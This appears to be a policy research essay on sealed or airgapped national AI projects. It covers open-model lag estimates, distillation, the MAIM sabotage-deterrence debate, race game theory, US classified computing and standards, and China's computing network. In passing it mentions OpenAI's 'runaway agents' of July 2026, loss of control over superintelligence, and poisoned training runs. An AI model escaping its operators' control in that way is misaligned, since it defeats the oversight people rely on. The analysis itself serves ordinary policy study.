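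China hasn't closed its models yet. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the new export rules as a proposal, with an exemption for technology that is already public. The ministry also plans automatic licences for open-source releases, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) explains that access over the internet would stay outside the restrictions. Under these rules, a Chinese company that kept its weights at home could still sell foreigners online access to its models, which is much closer to OpenAI's business than to the sealed zone in *AI 2027*.

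None of this gives the leader a reason to publish. Every method an American company reveals saves its rivals the experiments needed to find it, and rivals with few chips are the least able to run those experiments. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, defends openness on other grounds, arguing that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's runaway agents in July 2026. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, an article in The Next Web, answers that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

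### How many months secrecy could protect

Anyone can test an open-weight model, so researchers can measure how many months it trails closed models by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. Most leading open models are Chinese, so this lag is also a rough guide to how far China trails the United States in AI.

Epoch AI did this for general ability in May 2026, and in October it added a figure for hacking to its list of findings, *Open-weight models*. Two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran their own tests.

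| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they rely on different tests. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was only two months behind. The model did worse on the private tests that CAISI included. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, also found that public tests understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. Private tests may overstate the gap if the company hosting the open model runs it badly.

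A lag measured in months can also understate a large difference in ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, beat GLM-5.2 at hacking. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that in 41 attempts, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models achieved it in an average of 20 of 41 attempts.

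A lead of four to eight months is far shorter than the years that Aschenbrenner thought good security would give American companies. It also limits what a thief gains by copying a model already on sale, since the thief could have an equally good one within a year by waiting. An unreleased model would be worth more to steal. If isolation slowed the leader by 20%, the leader would lose six months of progress in two and a half years, about as much as the measured lead.

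Supporters of secrecy can answer that the lead is short because so much leaks. Open models were about three months behind the leaders in October 2025 and about four months behind in the first half of 2026, so their developers have roughly kept pace, although many have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. If they keep up by copying, slowing the leader also slows them, and the six months in the example overstate the harm from isolation.

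Epoch AI considers three explanations. It doubts that companies with few chips invent new methods faster than those with many. The companies with few chips do copy methods, and each breakthrough encourages others by showing what is possible. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, for example. But the leaders can copy too. That leaves distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. Epoch guesses that this reduces the computing needed by a factor of several, though probably less than ten. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1.

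An airgap around the training site won't prevent distillation as long as customers can use the finished model, because a follower can learn from the answers the leader sells without breaking in. The leader could train in isolation and hold each model back for three months, which would also delay followers that rely on those answers. But a follower that didn't rely on them would keep to its own schedule, leaving the leader only one to five months of sales before customers could download an equally good model. To stop distillation altogether, the leader would have to keep its best models from the public and find another way to pay for its chips.

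## The case that sealed national projects provoke rivals

A country could seal off its AI project without hurting its research and still end up less safe. Rivals who expect the project to give that country unbeatable military power have a reason to stop it, and when they see a guarded site being built, they may decide to act while they still can. People who take this view often share Aschenbrenner's belief that superintelligence would be decisive, but they disagree with him about what other states would do.

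Scholars of war and diplomacy have also written about this worry. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers that Perry World House and RAND commissioned on how a race towards AGI could destabilize relations between states.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known account is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in early 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

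*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers what a state would do if a rival were about to build superintelligence. If the rival kept control of it, it could design new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might find a way to disarm other countries' nuclear forces. Losing control of it would put everyone in danger. The state's survival is at risk either way, and promises from the rival won't help. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the paper's critics, points out that Russia would not be reassured by American promises of peaceful use.

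A rival state also has the means to interfere. Frontier data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that states will threaten to sabotage any project they see as a bid for dominance, and that the threat will deter such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate.

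The sabotage would start in secret. Spies would find out what the rival was building, and insiders or hackers might then spoil a training run so that the finished model performed worse than its makers expected. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on the site's power or cooling. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to make these steps clear in advance, because each one then shows how seriously the attacker takes the project and gives the rival a chance to stop.

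*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes reserving severe sabotage for especially dangerous work, above all an "intelligence recursion", its term for fully automated AI research. Such a recursion could set off the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner describes and turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one.

A state following MAIM threatens to break a rival's AI project before anyone can use it, whereas a nuclear power under mutual assured destruction threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. The attacker can stay anonymous, because a company that expects sabotage has reason to be careful whoever is behind it.

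Deterrence by threat of sabotage works only while AI projects remain easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They think that if a state does so anyway and refuses to negotiate, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

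A defender of the paper went further in a comment on *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney's critique of it. The commenter suggested that states might agree to centralize their chips, disclose what the chips were doing and leave the sites unhardened, and that a state could threaten to attack anyone who tried to build a large underground data centre. On this view, one big site is welcome because rivals can see and reach it, whereas Harris and Harris want one because guards can defend it.

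The same commenter counts stealing model weights as a mild form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. An airgapped site that kept out spies and hackers but not missiles would therefore leave a frightened rival with only the most violent options.

### *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating if its supporters' assumptions are true. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this, behave rationally and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman adopt these assumptions without defending them.

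A sealed national project would give a country a decisive advantage only if AI improved in a sudden leap, because if progress were gradual other countries would keep up or interfere in time. The AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. The rival might judge that a limited cyberattack or conventional strike on data centres and chip factories was less dangerous than letting the project succeed. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, because players don't face the consequences of a real war.

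Better security gives rivals more reason to attack, because they can no longer keep pace by stealing the research. With weaker security they can keep pace, and the leader gains little. Katzke and Futerman add that airgaps and intense surveillance may put off talented researchers, and that the resulting centralization would leave the project more exposed to a single strike.

They consider three ways in which a country might race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race. It might hide the project, though its electricity use, building work, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, which requires a race too close to leave anyone time for safety. This third case is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because the long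 lead he wants as a safety margin might convince a rival that it was losing, and so had less reason to hold back.

A country that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that a sudden leap in AI capability would leave little time to develop new control methods, and that those which worked on weaker systems might fail. If the country did keep control, whoever ran the project would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which is also Forethought's greatest fear.

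The argument is weaker against people who expect gradual progress, although they also have less reason to want a sealed project. A sudden leap is also a problem for Katzke and Futerman, because there would be little warning. Rivals would have to attack early, on weak evidence, or risk missing their chance.

Many supporters of a race regard it as regrettable but unavoidable. They are treating it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. They illustrate this with the following payoffs, with State A's number first. (In the paper's own table, B's number has to come first for the game to match the text.)

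| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability that B holds back. A's expected payoff is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if it races. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman therefore think treaty inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

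The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A government that expected to win, keep control of its AI and escape attack might value that outcome at 12. Racing would then be better whatever the other side did, so trust wouldn't help. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a rational state races. In their example, the United States sees a 10% risk of disaster if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad. The United States would hold back only if an agreement reduced the chance of China building it to below 10%.

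### When hardening reassures and when it invites attack

A state may want to harden its data centres only because it fears theft, without wanting to race. Hardening can, but doesn't always, create what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe.

Suppose that A and B each have an AI project worth 10 points to its owner. If a site is open, the other state steals from it or sabotages it, so the victim loses 4 points and the attacker gains 2. Hardening a site stops every attack but slows research, which lowers the project's value by 1 point. If both sites are open, each state ends up with 10 − 4 + 2 = 8 points. The table again gives A's number first.

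| | B stays open | B hardens |
|---|---|---|
| A stays open | 8, 8 | 6, 11 |
| A hardens | 11, 6 | 9, 9 |

Whatever the other does, each state does better by hardening, and both are better off than if they had stayed open. Hardening reassures them both because neither can gain by attacking any longer. If hardening slowed research enough to take 3 points from each state, each would still harden to protect itself, but both would end up with 7 points instead of 8. If it took more than 4, neither would harden.

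The example assumes that hardening is immediate and that the rival has nothing to fear from a protected project. But a site takes a year or more to build, and a rival may worry much more about what the project will produce than about losing the chance to steal from it.

Suppose state B sees a 30% chance that state A's project will let A dominate B, in which case B would lose 100 points. If B attacked the site, it would lose 10 points to retaliation and have a 50% chance of stopping the project. B has to decide while A is still building.

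| What B does | B's expected loss |
|---|---|
| Attacks now | 10 + half of 30 = 25 |
| Waits, and the finished site is impossible to attack | 30% of 100 = 30 |
| Waits, and can still attack later if it has to | 30% of (10 + 50) = 18 |

If hardening will put A's site out of reach, B attacks now, because it expects to lose 25 points by attacking and 30 by waiting. If the site will stay vulnerable, B prefers to wait and attack only if the project turns out to be as dangerous as it feared. The site is equally easy to attack today in both cases, and B attacks early only because it won't be able to attack later. Secrecy can have the same effect, since B can't wait for a warning sign it won't be able to see.

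A could harden more safely by starting sooner, while superintelligence still seems far off and B sees less risk of being dominated. If B put that risk at only 15%, it would expect to lose 17.5 points by attacking and 15 by waiting, so it would let A finish. This supports Aschenbrenner's advice to tighten security early. B would also wait if it doubted that sabotage would work. If it saw a 30% chance of being dominated and only a 30% chance that an attack would stop the project, it would expect to lose 31 points by attacking and 30 by waiting.

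The threat of an early attack may stop A from hardening at all. In the first example, A gets 11 points if it hardens alone. If hardening provoked an attack that reduced its score by 6, A would get 5, and would do better to leave its site open and get 8. This is how MAIM should work, but it works only if A knows that B would attack.

RAND has built a more formal model in which states decide whether to speed up AGI development by weighing the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks. Perceptions matter just as much when state A hardens its training site, because state B decides whether to attack based on what it believes about the project, even if A only wanted to keep thieves out.

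### Whether the threat would work

Critics of MAIM doubt that anyone would believe the threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made this case in a March 2025 RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later summarized their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. They also warned that the two would watch each other so closely that a misunderstanding could set off "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

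The objection about hundreds of targets applies to an industry spread across many sites. If a state moved most of its chips to one or two sites, its rivals would have far fewer targets to hit, and their threat to attack would be easier to believe.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence closely enough to work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI advances in small steps, and no single step obviously justifies an attack. Rivals may not see the work if developers hide data centres or spread training over many places. Even if they see it, they may not be able to judge how dangerous the AI is. Sabotage may also only delay a developer, who can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere.

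Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a clear enough line, and that deterrence doesn't need precise lines anyway. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects in *Refining MAIM* that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. If that proves wrong, they say, states could agree on an earlier line and use inspections to enforce it.

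As evidence that vague threats can work, they mention American generals who have said that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody has taken down the American power grid, but perhaps nobody has had a good enough reason to. Wildeford and Delaney use much the same threat, from the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, to argue the opposite, that China might not dare to sabotage an American project if the response could be nuclear. They argue that its leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If the American threat protects the power grid, it may also protect the data centres that depend on the grid.

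Rehman and colleagues also question why a state would give in to a threat of sabotage. Stopping its project would cost it much the same as having rivals sabotage the work, so it may as well continue and hope they don't succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to divert money from research to hardening and might choose less dangerous methods. This is a weaker claim than saying that no power would dare to bid for dominance.

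They also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply that description to the pursuit of dominance, and consider sabotaging it self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people today see training an AI as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this view to change as governments grasp the danger, noting that Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

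They add that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but it doesn't show that announcing threats would make the race safer. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could instead harden its projects, hide their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed lines. The commenter who defended MAIM accepted that the strategy was plausible but thought it destabilizing.

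### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely, and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. They would also disperse, conceal and harden their AI infrastructure. He argues that peace lasted during the Cold War because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, not because of constant threats of pre-emption. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller also propose deterring conflict by making the industry more resilient.

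Mazarr recommends much of the protection that Hendrycks and Khoja warn against. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and often with years between a discovery and its practical use. No single project would then give a country sudden dominance, so a rival would have little reason to strike before a hardened site was finished. If he is wrong, hardening could give a rival a reason to strike early, before it lost the chance. His proposal also relies on dispersal, so it gives less support for hardening one enormous site.

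According to Mazarr, neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to be preparing for a sudden loss of power. American officials think they are ahead and can stay ahead, and most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a long competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If that is right, a hardened site would be less likely to provoke an attack today than in the closing-window example. He warns that this could change if one country came to believe it faced strategic defeat.

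Others still disagree about whether states could agree to hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, is sceptical. It argues that China, which is behind in models and hardware, gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. It also thinks arms control is the wrong tool for AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and can't be counted like missiles.

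Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, since inspectors could hardly tell military uses from civilian ones and might learn military secrets while trying. They want to limit only projects aimed at superintelligence, which would need the largest data centres and wouldn't yet be part of the wider economy. They admit limiting these projects would be harder if developers could train such a system across many sites or with far fewer chips. NIPP's objection would still matter if the country that was behind expected to cheat successfully.

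A race might also lead to war even if no one attacks a data centre. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

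## What the United States and China have built so far

Neither government has publicly announced a sealed national project to train frontier models. In the United States, the armed forces, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories have secure computing systems, which they mostly use to run finished models or process secret data. American companies still do the large training runs in their own data centres. China is connecting its data centres into a national network and renting out the capacity.

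| Project | Stage in 2026 | Training or running models | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal land for AI data centres | Available since 2025 | Either | Depends on the operator |
| AI models in US classified systems | In use | Running | Classified networks |
| Pentagon plan for classified data | Under discussion in March | Further training of existing models | Guarded sites, cleared staff |
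| US nuclear weapons agency's cloud | Announced in June | Mainly simulation and data analysis | Classified network linking many sites |
| CoreWeave and Leidos | Announced in July | Either | SCIFs |
| Genesis Mission | First 278 projects chosen in July | Mostly AI for science | Varies by project |
| China's national computing network | Partly built | Both | Connected by design |

### Classified computing in the United States

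The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on high-security data centres for military and intelligence use. It recommends technical standards for these centres, but it doesn't recommend that companies move their own training into them.

An executive order of January 2025 made federal sites available for AI data centres, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS called for faster permits and better security for data centres and high-risk models. The chips at these sites can still belong to a private company and serve customers over the internet.

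The Pentagon's plan is the only one of these that clearly concerns training. In March 2026 officials were discussing whether to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays an MIT Technology Review report. Some models already answer questions about classified material, for example to analyse targets in Iran, but they aren't trained on it. Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would be trained further in an accredited data centre on material such as surveillance reports. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon intends to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

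The most expensive training would still happen in the company's ordinary data centre. The accredited centre would protect the classified data and the military version of the model, but a spy could steal the original weights from the company. The military version would need more protection than the original because its weights would contain some of the classified intelligence.

In June the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, announced a classified cloud built with Amazon Web Services. NNSA (2026) describes it as the first cloud with agency-wide permission to process Secret/Restricted Data, a category for nuclear weapons secrets. It connects laboratories, factories and other sites around the country, whose staff use it for engineering, simulation and data analysis. The agency's first work under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to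 speed up science with AI, will also run on it.

NNSA's announcement mentions neither the training of a large model nor an airgap. A network of ten sites can still be airgapped if private lines connect the sites and none of them is connected to the internet.

On the same day, Amazon launched a similar service for contractors' classified work and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*).

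A month later CoreWeave, which rents chips to the biggest AI companies, announced that it would put its platform inside SCIF-accredited data centres for intelligence and defence agencies. The contractor Leidos would handle accreditation, secure design and cyber operations. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, writes that the constraint is clearance, not chips. Customers can train models as well as run them on CoreWeave's kind of computing, so the plan could in principle lead to training inside secure facilities. But SCIF accreditation is a standard for rooms, and doesn't determine which other machines a computer inside may connect to or how large a training run would fit.

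### The Genesis Mission and the national laboratories

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery by connecting AI, supercomputers and national laboratories. Officials compare its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also used the Manhattan Project as a comparison in 2024, but it wanted a race to AGI. According to Huxiu's *美国启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese account of the programme, the Department of Energy picked 278 projects in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026.

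Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories lead 87 and companies lead 19. The 342 participating institutions include 142 universities and 157 companies. The large number of participants suggests that the projects were not meant to be siloed.

Federal commitments to Genesis exceed $5 billion. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* puts planned AI spending by leading American companies at $725 billion for 2026 alone, about 145 times as much. Some of those companies also help pay for Genesis. In October, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and others pledged more than $1 billion, according to 72news.ru's *Белый дом объявил о более чем 1 млрд долларов для миссии Genesis* (2026), which relays an Axios report. The historian Adam Tooze argued in a Financial Times column that month that AI is not the new Manhattan Project, and the spending figures support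 his argument.

*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the national laboratories' classified nuclear weapons systems run on closed, airgapped networks. For related unclassified research, the laboratories often train models, prepare data and collaborate in less restricted spaces, including the cloud.

Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, another case of the government using models that a company trained. Congress has given the Department of Energy $150 million through 2026 to create new AI models with industry. That is less than the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra, a 2023 Google model.

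CSIS worries that mixing commercial AI with nuclear work could turn a theft into a crisis. A hacker who broke into a laboratory's research network to steal a company's AI might look like a spy preparing to attack nuclear systems, and the United States might retaliate much more harshly than it would for ordinary theft. That prospect could deter some thieves, but others might target the laboratories' partners, whose security varies. The administration has proposed an American Science Cloud for sharing scientific data among government, universities and industry, and CSIS wants the most sensitive data to stay inside the laboratories.

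### Standards for training sites

The Foundation for American Innovation concluded in February 2026 that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. The standards work well for ordinary data centres, but the operator of a training site has to either treat it as an ordinary data centre or invent its own rules, with no agreed way to prove that those rules are good enough. This finding covers only the simplest case, a site with one owner and one user that does nothing but train models. Sites that several companies share, or that also run finished models, raise further problems.

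As a stopgap, the foundation recommends starting with the strictest controls the US government already publishes for ordinary systems and adding rules for AI. Operators would treat checkpoint storage as highly privileged, isolate the network that manages the servers, and plan for incidents such as a poisoned training run. The foundation also found that, outside classified settings, data-centre standards rarely deal adequately with the signals that equipment gives off. Harris and Harris want entirely new buildings because of those signals.

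In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes many of the existing standards, released a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) and took comments until 25 September. Guo and Tomlinson wrote it partly in response to the AI Action Plan. They start from NIST's guidance for scientific supercomputers and examine how AI data centres differ. Their model data centre has four zones: the chips, the storage, the systems administrators use to manage the site, and an access zone that deals with users and outside networks. The access zone handles much more than it does in a supercomputer, and the storage may take in outside data and share models with other parties.

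This describes a connected data centre. An airgapped site would need a much smaller access zone and controlled transfer of everything going in or out.

The draft covers only the computing environment. A related project covers the perimeter, building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff. The draft therefore does not address the electrical transformers that worry Harris and Harris, or insider threats that depend on whom a company hires. Private companies may choose whether to use the draft, and NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems only if the officials responsible for those systems approve.

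NIST's workshop on 22 and 23 July covered more demanding proposals. The programme (NIST, 2026) includes talks on the draft SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for AI data centres. Another talk covered "AI705", which adapts the government's SCIF rules to work areas at frontier AI sites. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave opening remarks, and staff from the Pentagon's supercomputing programme chaired several sessions. The military and intelligence agencies are clearly following this work, although none of it binds companies yet.

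### Moves towards compulsory security

In late 2026, politicians in Washington argued mostly about what AI models can do and who may use American chips, and paid less attention to how companies guard their training sites.

An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order explicitly doesn't authorize compulsory licences, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Conner (2026) nonetheless called the system de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. As of mid-October, the administration had still not published the framework for the system, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

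The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 10 November, would make government reviews compulsory. Developers would have to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine their most powerful models before release, and could usually release them only after following its recommendations. The reviewers would look for capabilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A model could pass this review even if its weights were poorly secured.

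Another House bill, from 22 October, does deal with theft. It would have NIST work with companies on voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that the bill sets no deadline for developing them.

Both bills were in committee when MeriTalk reported on them, and they will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress meets in January. Eleven other AI bills cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In November, lawmakers from both parties were trying to use the annual defence bill to limit chip exports, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats won both chambers that month and will control them from January. They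 have promised to investigate AI companies and Nvidia.

The security of U.S. AI companies is still mostly left to the companies themselves. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) urged Washington to treat it as a national responsibility and not as "a private business decision".

### Where China puts its chips

China's national plan for computing spreads data centres across the country. In 2022 the government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, which sends work from the crowded coast to western provinces with cheap power and land. The programme has eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* gives the example of a start-up in Shanghai that trains its models in Inner Mongolia. The start-up could not do this remotely if the Inner Mongolia site were airgapped.

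The network is growing quickly, at least according to state media. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) puts the country's AI computing capacity in June at 2,185 exaflops (billion billion calculations a second), 177% more than a year earlier. Chinese statistics usually count calculations at 16-bit precision, at which an H100 performs about a thousandth of an exaflop, so the total would equal roughly 2.2 million H100s. *AI 2027* assumed 3 million by then, but its figure included smuggled chips, which official statistics might omit.

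China Daily also describes a national platform that will "centrally pool" computing resources and connect 31 provincial-level regions. The platform is a marketplace with more than 10,000 business users and over 200 suppliers. Its customers decide what to train, so the pooled resources are not a single project under one management.

The Chinese government is preparing to spend about $295 billion on data centres over five years, according to Bloomberg, whose unnamed sources described the plan as an early draft. It would join scattered sites into one network by 2028, with Chinese suppliers such as Huawei providing at least 80% of the technology. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the new centres. Spending would average $59 billion a year, about a twelfth of what leading American companies planned to spend in 2026. This comparison overstates the gap, since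 the Chinese figure leaves out spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and data centres cost less to build in China.

Local politics also spreads China's chips across many cities. Officials win promotion by delivering visible results in fields that Beijing favours, so cities compete for AI companies. Many offer vouchers that pay 30 to 60% of the cost of renting training chips. American Affairs reports that a voucher is typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, though Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, has offered up to $1.1 million. A single guarded zone would take companies and credit away from every other city, so most local officials would have reason to oppose it. Beijing could overrule them, as it did when it steered some western provinces into supplying data centres for the coast.

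China's computing sites are somewhat clustered by region. By mid-2026, 20 of the country's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia and invested more than 200 billion yuan (roughly $29 billion). They chose the region for its cheap wind and solar power, its cool climate and a network delay to Beijing of at most 5 milliseconds, which is useful only to sites that stay online.

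Licensing records for American chips show a similar spread. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. The two largest allocations they mention, to Tencent and Alibaba, make up about a quarter of the total. None of the chips had shipped by then, so the records show only where they were approved to go.

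China's published plans for 2026 suggest a different course from the single zone and merged companies that *AI 2027* imagined for that year. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with capable models of their own. American Affairs concludes that the central government hasn't yet settled on a single approach to AI. The government's "AI Plus" plan aims to raise AI adoption in six key areas of the economy and government to 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. That goal calls for computing that hospitals, factories and offices can access.

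The Chinese government could still decide to combine the companies' research and chips. Remler points out that Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and that no company could refuse a request from the Communist Party. An order might therefore be enough to merge the research. Gathering the chips would take longer, though the $295 billion plan would help, because state companies would already be running a large share of the chips.

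Travel limits, which DeepSeek's staff reportedly face, make it harder for researchers to take knowledge abroad, but they don't silo it, because colleagues can still share it at home. A secret military site could exist alongside the public network. The government would have little reason to disclose one, and published plans for a commercial network can't rule it out.

### Frontier sites in other countries

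Some Americans want to concentrate AI computing at secured sites at home, but their government also helps companies build it abroad. In May 2025 the United States made deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia allowing large exports of advanced chips. That month, OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. The chip deals had strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of users, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

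The argument for building abroad is that other countries will use AI from some supplier, and the United States wants that supplier to be American. *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, from the British research organisation GovAI, recommends financing data centres in important foreign markets, training people there to use AI, and signing trade agreements that favour American suppliers and enforce strong security. *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, also supports the two federal programmes that finance such projects, the American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica, and recommends adding new security guarantees to them.

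A site abroad is harder to control than one at home because its owner depends on another government for police, electricity and permission to operate. The site also holds copies of the weights, whether it trains models or only runs them. A government that thought frontier weights were its most valuable secret would probably send older models abroad and train the newest at home.

Chinese companies also rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which gives them computing power that export controls keep out of China. On 16 November the Commerce Department tried to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies from China and other restricted countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that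 linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by renting a little from each.

The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The largest AI site in June 2025 had 400 times as many. If Washington enforces the rule, Chinese companies will have to do more of their training in China, and a larger share of their chips will be within their own government's reach. But officials will consider licence applications case by case, so the effect depends on how many they approve.

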